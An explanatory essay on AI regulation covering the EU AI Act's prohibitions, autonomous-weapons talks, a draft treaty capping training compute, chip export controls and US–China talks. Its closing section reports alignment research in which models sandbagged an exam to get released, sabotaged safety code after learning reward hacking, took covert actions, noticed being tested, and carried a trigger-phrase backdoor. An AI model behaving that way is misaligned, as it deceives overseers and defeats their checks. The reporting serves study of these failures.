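The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 5 contains the outright prohibitions, and the first eight have applied since February 2025, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, notes. They cover:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause them significant harm;
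- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- scoring people on their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
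- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people at a distance in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also forbidden AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. These two prohibitions, the newest in the article, followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok had briefly let users make sexualised pictures of real people, including Sweden's deputy prime minister, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized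 deepfakes takes effect*.

An image generator can produce both holiday pictures and fake nudes, so the drafters had to decide when a general tool becomes illegal. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if it intends the system to produce the forbidden material. It also breaks the rule if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A system's ability to produce the material does not by itself break the rule. Safeguards include removing certain images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output. Forbidding misuse in the terms of service alone would probably not be enough. Users break the rule only if they deliberately make the forbidden material.

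A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for most other breaches of the Act is €15 million or 3%, according to Mondaq's *Enforcement And Transparency Obligations Under The EU AI Act* (2026). The Act can also apply to companies outside Europe if they sell their systems there or people there use their output.

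Enforcement has started slowly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office polices systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle the rest. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed their regulators fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the new ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but the sites were easy to find, and regulators had known the date for months.

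On the same day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It did so under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act on 29 August. These concerned the safety and training data of general-purpose models, not prohibited practices, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). No regulator appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026, although enforcement powers took effect later than the first prohibitions.

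### The talks on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it does not cover weapons, the use of AI that most obviously kills people. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI, and a drone whose pilot chooses the targets by remote control is not autonomous in this sense.

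Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group adopted its latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript (2026). Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the agreed text, which defines the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The experts did not settle whether the eventual rules would be binding.

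A large majority of governments want negotiations on autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN resolution calling for them, 5 voted against and 9 abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and those abstaining included China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, where all members consider disarmament proposals before the full Assembly votes. The full Assembly adopted the previous year's resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Such resolutions put political pressure on governments but cannot bind them.

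The Convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement.

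The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The states that weakened the mandate can also block the result in 2028. Some observers want to pursue a treaty outside the Convention, where willing countries could make one without those states, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

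### Would battlefield robots save lives?

McGinnis thought such a treaty would be a mistake even if countries could agree on it. He argued that wars will happen with or without AI, and gave three reasons to expect that replacing soldiers with robots would be an improvement. First, robots make conventional armies less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons, which reduces the value of those weapons. Second, armies kill partly to protect their own soldiers, so a country that risks only machines can more readily use stun guns and other non-lethal weapons. Third, robots favour technologically advanced countries, above all the United States, which McGinnis considered the best enforcer of peaceful conduct.

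He added that robots might eventually distinguish civilians from fighters better than other weapons do. The law of war could then require more care, since an army has less excuse for heavy fire when its own soldiers' lives are not at stake.

His evidence came mostly from the Predator, a drone the United States used against terrorists in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The American military had 10 Predators in 2001 and 180 by the end of 2007. But human crews flew them and decided when to fire. The Predator's record may show that removing soldiers from danger reduces the need for large invasions, but it is not evidence for or against letting a machine choose the targets.

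The treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants is compatible with much of McGinnis's case. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and those designed or used to attack people directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons. Armies could still send remotely controlled robots to clear mines or fight in contaminated areas, which would keep their own soldiers out of danger.

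Supporters of a treaty also doubt that better machines would make wars less deadly overall. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the First Committee warned in a 2025 resolution that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict. If robots halved the deaths in an average war but led leaders to fight three times as often, total deaths would rise by half. McGinnis compared battles with and without robots but did not consider whether robots would lead to more battles.

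His third reason depends on advanced countries keeping their lead. Excélsior reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warns these weapons are fairly cheap to make and could multiply quickly. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get them. A ten-year American advantage isn't worth it if every militia can buy the same weapon afterwards.

Autonomous weapons also make it hard to assign responsibility. If one kills a family, the commander may say he could not have foreseen it, and the programmer never chose the target. Greater accuracy would make such cases rarer but would not settle who should be held responsible. Some governments would object even to a perfectly accurate weapon. In 2023 Egypt's representative told the First Committee that algorithms must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves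 New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

McGinnis's strongest argument is that a ban would empower "the worst nations on earth", because they would ignore it and nobody could verify compliance. Russia's and North Korea's votes fit that prediction well. But even if some countries refused to sign, the others could still build defences against autonomous weapons, such as jammers and interceptors, and a treaty could explicitly permit these. The ban would put its members at a much greater disadvantage if only an autonomous weapon could stop another one, which may become true as attacks get faster than people can react.

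### How far use bans reach catastrophic risk

Bans on particular uses are usually easier to apply than a ban on superintelligence. An official can upload a test photograph to an undressing website and see what it produces, but nobody has an equally simple test of whether a system exceeds human ability in most domains. Bans on particular uses also preserve more of the technology's benefits. Doctors may still use software that recognises emotions, and artists may still generate images.

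The advantage shrinks when the use is secret. Anews points out that public information does not always show how much a human was involved in a particular attack. Two drones might differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and an army could change that setting after inspectors leave.

Most of Article 5 concerns privacy, discrimination and personal dignity, and almost none of it concerns civilisation-scale disasters. The EU deals with those elsewhere in the Act, by requiring providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). European legislators thus did not rely on use bans for the greatest dangers, and there are good reasons for that.

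One difficulty with banning particular uses is that the same model can serve both permitted and forbidden ones. A model that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Making biological weapons is already illegal, and a person planning mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by another law against using AI to do it. The law therefore has to require the provider to prevent the misuse, as the EU's new rule on sexual images does.

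Safeguards that are adequate for images may not prevent a catastrophe. Suppose people make 100,000 attempts to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 99.9% of them, so about 100 succeed. If the attempts were to make fake nudes, the safeguards would prevent most of the harm, although about 100 people would still be victims. But if even one success produced a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, the safeguards would have failed. To prevent that, legislators might have to ban the capability itself or keep the model from the public, and both go further than banning a particular use.

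Bans on particular uses can also miss loss of control, which can happen during training or testing. When OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face in July 2026, no customer was using them for a forbidden purpose. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites the incident as an example of the risks that the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models address. Article 5 would have done little, since it covers systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses, and the Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market.

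A few use bans could still limit the damage from a runaway system. For example, a law might forbid letting AI launch nuclear weapons or run a power grid without human approval, so such a system could directly control fewer dangerous machines. This protection would be incomplete because a system able to break into computers might also take over remotely controlled weapons, or deceive the people whose approval it needed.

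Legislators could also forbid developers to use AI to build more capable AI without close human supervision. This counts as a use even though it happens inside the developer's laboratory, and Casar has named self-improving AI as a target of the American bill. Forbidding it would address loss of control much more directly than anything in Article 5. The rule would also be much harder to check, because asking a model for help with some code differs only in degree from having it run the whole research programme. Inspectors would need access to the developer's computers and records, as they would to enforce a development ban.

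## Can a ban on AI development be enforced?

Enforcing a ban on AI development requires inspectors to find the people who break it and the machines they use. In 2010 McGinnis gave four reasons to think inspectors would fail: people can do AI research in a garage, there are many routes to strong AI and probably more to be discovered, a treaty would be too hard to verify, and states will not give up a military advantage. He also doubted that a government could enforce a ban on its own residents, because the research is cheap and the inventions are lucrative.

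### The garage and the data centre

McGinnis wrote two years before neural networks began to dominate AI, and that change weakened his point about the garage most. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about 40 years to perform that many operations. Developers now train their best models on 100,000 chips or more. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the largest sites use hundreds of megawatts. Satellites can photograph a site that size, and the local power company knows where it is.

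The chips are also hard to make. According to MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, so these bottlenecks may not last.

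But McGinnis was talking about research, which can still be done in a small room. The Google team that invented the transformer in 2017 trained its largest version on a single machine with eight chips in three and a half days. A ban can therefore stop people from building the largest systems much more easily than it can stop them from learning how to build them cheaply.

His claim about many routes is harder to judge. Nearly every leading system is a large neural network trained on specialised chips, so developers have in practice taken one route. A ban would give them a reason to look for others. MIRI's researchers admit that their agreement would fail if a method that needed little computing power succeeded. They also point out that since 2024 developers have made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which a limit on training would not restrict.

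### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

McGinnis's remaining claims are about verification and the will of states. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's November 2025 draft is much more detailed. Under it, the United States and China would lead through an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed, and a technical body would do the daily work. MIRI wants the whole world to join eventually. It estimates that an American pause would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else did.

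The agreement would begin with limits on training compute, in three bands:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only methods on an official list.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

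Some companies already train models with more computation than the upper limit allows. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit, and the pause in the American bill starts only at ten times the limit. Many older models above the limit have open weights, and nobody can recall them, so the draft would instead restrict further training of these models to 10²³ operations.

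The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would seldom need to apply this definition, because the agreement would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Next, governments would register the chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and list the chips by type, location and serial number. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories where this was not possible would have to stop making them. Most of the factories that make these chips are in Taiwan, which China claims. MIRI suggests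 copying the way international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear plants, although Taiwan is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so linking chips with slow cables would make it impractical to train new AI while still letting people use existing AI. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

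The draft would also forbid research on better general-purpose training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Finally, a country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which could include pre-emptive action in self-defence. That threat is serious for a small country but much weaker between nuclear powers, since neither the United States nor China could bomb the other's data centres without risking the war that a treaty should prevent. The main deterrent for those two would be knowing that if one resumed development, the other would too.

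### Could a country hide a violation?

MIRI thinks inspectors and intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000. The table shows MIRI's estimates and how long each cluster would need for three sizes of training run, assuming H100s working at half their maximum speed. The largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025.

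| Hidden chips | Chance of discovery, according to MIRI | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to match GPT-4's training | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Low | 2 years | 40 years | 1,000 years |
| 100 | Fairly low | 4 months | 6 years | 160 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 8 months | 16 years |
| 10,000 | Probably high | 1 day | 3 weeks | 19 months |

A country that hid 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, quite possibly without anyone noticing, but it would need 16 years to match a model that people could use in 2025. Even if the agreement failed to prevent many small violations, it could still keep a secret project from overtaking everyone else, as long as cheats had no better algorithms than the rest of the world.

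Using several methods of checking would make even small violations riskier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. A device might tap the network cables or estimate the amount of computing from the power supply. If each layer missed a violation 30% of the time and they failed independently, all six would miss it about once in 1,400 times. A government that planned its deception carefully would try to defeat several layers at once, so the true chance of missing a violation would be higher.

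The bigger weakness is that engineers have not built or properly tested much of this equipment. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that chips able to withstand tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop, and in late 2025 it knew of no significant progress since. Until such chips exist, the alternatives are to keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off. Baker and colleagues also concentrate on projects that use thousands of high-end chips, so their methods would not find a cluster of 100 chips in a warehouse.

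Under the MIRI draft, China and the United States could also each veto inspections of their own suspicious sites. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed unanimously, and both countries sit on the Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. MIRI expects both powers to run their own intelligence operations anyway, and a refusal would itself be alarming. Still, anyone negotiating a real treaty should probably copy the Convention's rule.

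None of this provides certainty, but it is much better than nothing, which is what McGinnis expected. Governments could verify compliance with a limit on very large training runs fairly soon, but they have no comparable way to verify compliance with a ban on research.

### Better algorithms erode the limit

That gap matters because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Training GPT-4 took 20 times as many operations as MIRI's upper limit allows. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model as good as GPT-4 will fit under the limit after ln 20 ÷ ln *g* years. That is 2.7 years if efficiency triples yearly, or 1.7 years if it grows sixfold. Matching Grok 4, whose training run was 25 times larger than GPT-4's, would take about 5.7 years or 3.5 years at the same rates.

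Estimates of *g* range from about 1.7 to 60. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that the compute needed for a given score in image recognition had halved every 16 months since 2012, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Anson Ho and colleagues, whose 2024 study MIRI relies on, found roughly a threefold yearly gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range from 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei guessed about four in January 2025. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, compared models released since 2023 and got between 16 and 60, though he warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes.

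| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until GPT-4's capability fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 |
| Amodei | 4 | 2.2 |
| Scher, low | 16 | 1.1 |
| Scher, high | 60 | 0.7 |

The estimates differ partly because Ho's team looked at the initial training of a model, while Scher included the later training that teaches it to reason or follow instructions. Developers also often train small models on the answers of larger ones. This lets the small models catch up with little computing power, but a ban would stop people from making new larger models to learn from. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs, and that small models have improved much more slowly. If they are right, a low limit would slow progress and so stay effective for longer than the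 table suggests.

Officials could respond by lowering the limit, but at Ho's rate they would have to divide it by three every year to keep the best legal model from improving. In a little over four years, the limit would fall from 10²⁴ to 10²², which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. Eventually officials would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which MIRI says would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

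This is why MIRI wants to restrict research, although it says such restrictions are normally a bad idea. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers and that a few hundred of them are critical. Governments could interview that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Some of them could work on a new method at home with a few chips.

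American law offers some precedent for forbidding the spread of ideas. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The government also treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export until 1996, but PGP, an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, spread around the world anyway. The code for an improved training algorithm may be no longer than PGP's. Governments could probably stop companies from funding research on such algorithms and journals from publishing it, which would slow the research considerably. A compute limit might well hold for a decade if research were also slowed, but probably not on its own.

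### What made earlier prohibitions hold or fail

MIRI draws most on the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty has held fairly well because making bomb fuel requires large, conspicuous plants, the United States and the Soviet Union both disliked new rivals, and many countries could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. North Korea, one of McGinnis's two examples of failure, is a more complicated case than he allowed. Inspectors found evidence of undeclared plutonium there in the early 1990s, but North Korea still built its bombs because other countries could not agree on a response strong enough to stop it.

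The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrict the strongest states most, and they would be giving up something they expected to have soon.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 asked even the strongest states to give up their weapons, but it provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the programme only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. The convention, which Joy used as his hopeful example, is better evidence that a signature means little when a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine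 laboratory and nobody is allowed inside. Pasechnik's case also supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, though he defected 17 years after the convention was signed.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been far more successful. Nearly all production of the gases that destroy the ozone layer has stopped. Only a few companies made them, substitutes were available, members refused to trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, and rich countries helped poor ones pay for the change. Cheating can also be detected from a distance. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas had risen, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. AI chips also have few producers. But AGI probably has no substitute, as Sotala and Yampolskiy noted, and a secret training run can't be detected by sampling the air.

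Human cloning shows that restraint can last with hardly any enforcement. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet nobody has produced a verified human clone. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration in 2005, though dozens of countries have their own laws. Most people find the idea repugnant, and a country gains no wealth or power from cloning people. The same would be true of superintelligence if leaders came to believe that it would kill them too, but most now expect it to make their countries richer and stronger.

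Katja Grace, who later led the survey of AI researchers, collected many more cases in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also held back nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic alteration of human embryos, often without any treaty and even when this put them at some disadvantage. Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that nobody can stop a useful technology, since public disapproval, professional ethics and cautious regulators have slowed many of them. It is weaker evidence against McGinnis's claim about military advantage, because few of the technologies would decide a war.

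The arms treaties are better evidence for that, and they show that he overstated his case. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. States have accepted such limits when their rivals accepted them too and each side could check the other's compliance. But they have also abandoned them, as Japan did when it announced in 1934 that it was leaving the naval treaty. Within a decade it was at war with two of the other signatories. Leaving an AI agreement could be quicker, because a country that had kept its chips running under inspection could start a large training run as soon as it sent the inspectors home. MIRI acknowledges this risk and accepts it so that people can go on using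 existing AI.

### What chip export controls have shown

The United States has been trying to control AI chips since 2022. It wants to stay ahead of China rather than prevent superintelligence, but officials face many of the same practical problems they would face in enforcing a ban. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts that Washington had to tighten its rules after only a year, partly because Nvidia was designing chips that fell just below the thresholds. Developers under a compute limit would also be tempted to design systems that fall just below it.

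Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The Biden administration extended its licensing rules to the whole world in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce them and did not replace them until November 2026. In the meantime, data centres in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence and sell computing time to Chinese customers. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) cites an S&P Global estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia. The new rules require overseas data centres to identify their final customers in China and several other countries, and add licensing requirements for five countries through which smugglers may send chips.

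Smuggling has been substantial, but the American government's own policy changes weakened the controls most. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro in an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. That would buy about 80,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price, or fewer of the newer, more expensive ones. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the government approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, perhaps ten times as many as in the smuggling case. Most or all were at least as fast as an H100, and if they all worked together, they could in about a week do as much computation as it took to train Grok 4. Chinese companies may not have received them all, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported in mid-November that Nvidia had stopped the sales.

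Technology for tracking chips is coming into use. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* describes an Nvidia tool that reports which chips a data centre has and where they are. A treaty's register of chips would need much the same information. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia says it will require some overseas cloud companies to use it. But it cannot replace inspection of what the chips are computing. Nvidia has also opposed a law that would make location checks compulsory, though Congress may include one such measure, the Chip Security Act, in the defence bill it expects to pass in December.

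Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export bans push Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, the controls could make any later treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors could count chips more easily while nearly all of them come from one factory system, and China has strong reasons to build a second.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

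The controls have also made talks harder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI that might escape control. Chinese officials treated the danger as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

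Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. After a summit in September, the White House said that a new dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to have a channel for warning each other about incidents, though the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

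Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi as wanting AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

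As of early December 2026, the two governments have announced no limit on training and no inspections. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that even for the warning channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on and probably assign technical staff to the job. MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement in stages begins similarly, with transparency and measures to build trust, and the limits on training come later.

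## Can AI be made safe before it becomes dangerous?

How long a temporary ban would have to last depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Yudkowsky predicted in 2001 that even a hurried project would spend at least ten times as much work on the rest of an AI as on making it friendly. McGinnis wrote in 2010 that programmers could fix indifference in an AI much more easily than malice. Neither had a capable system to experiment on. Researchers now have many, and can often correct a bad behaviour once they know how to measure it. They are much worse at predicting which bad behaviours training will produce, and at telling whether a correction has changed a system's aims or only how it acts during tests.

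### Narrow training with broad effects

For *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight chosen questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

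Betley's team also trained models on slightly different examples to find the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a class about security, so the flaws alone did not explain the change. The original model seems to have learned something more general about the kind of assistant that would trick an unsuspecting user. The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain phrase. This model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

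The damage is easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in June 2025 that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough. Prevention looks harder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to find one that taught a narrow task equally well without the wider harm, but had no real success. They found that a model's internal activity before the extra training helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which might one day give developers a warning.

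Betley's team caused the problem deliberately, but ordinary cheating can cause it too. Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a model sometimes earns the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard training in polite conversation made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved as an agent carrying out long tasks with software tools. The best remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour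 fell by 75% to 90%.

The models in these experiments acquired tendencies that nobody had chosen, as a side effect of learning something else, whereas McGinnis had expected AI to be merely indifferent. Developers can remove such tendencies only after finding them.

### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to stop AI models from taking covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that its user or developer would want. In one test, models learned that their developers would not release them if they did too well on a chemistry exam, and some then gave wrong answers on purpose.

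The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to think through a short list of principles before acting. The principles forbade covert actions and required the models to be open about their reasoning. On 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

That is about a thirtyfold improvement, but a rate of 0.4% would still produce 4,000 covert actions in a million such situations. The tests were designed to elicit covert actions, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. But if developers give their agents thirty times as much work, the number of covert actions will be about the same as before the improvement.

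A more serious difficulty is that the models often recognised the tests. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers found many remarks there about being evaluated. The training made such remarks more common. The researchers also found evidence that this awareness itself reduces covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models noticing the test, but the researchers could not say how much. They could study this only because the models' written reasoning was readable, and later models may write less of it or write it less honestly.

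### AI systems that do alignment research

If people find corrections too slowly, AI systems might help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive a score. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules forbade them to copy answers from a stronger model.

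The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result a method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's rate of truthful answers from 60% to 90% gains 30 of the 40 missing percentage points, so it closes 75% of the gap. For all ten faults, the leading method also did better than no training on a test the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

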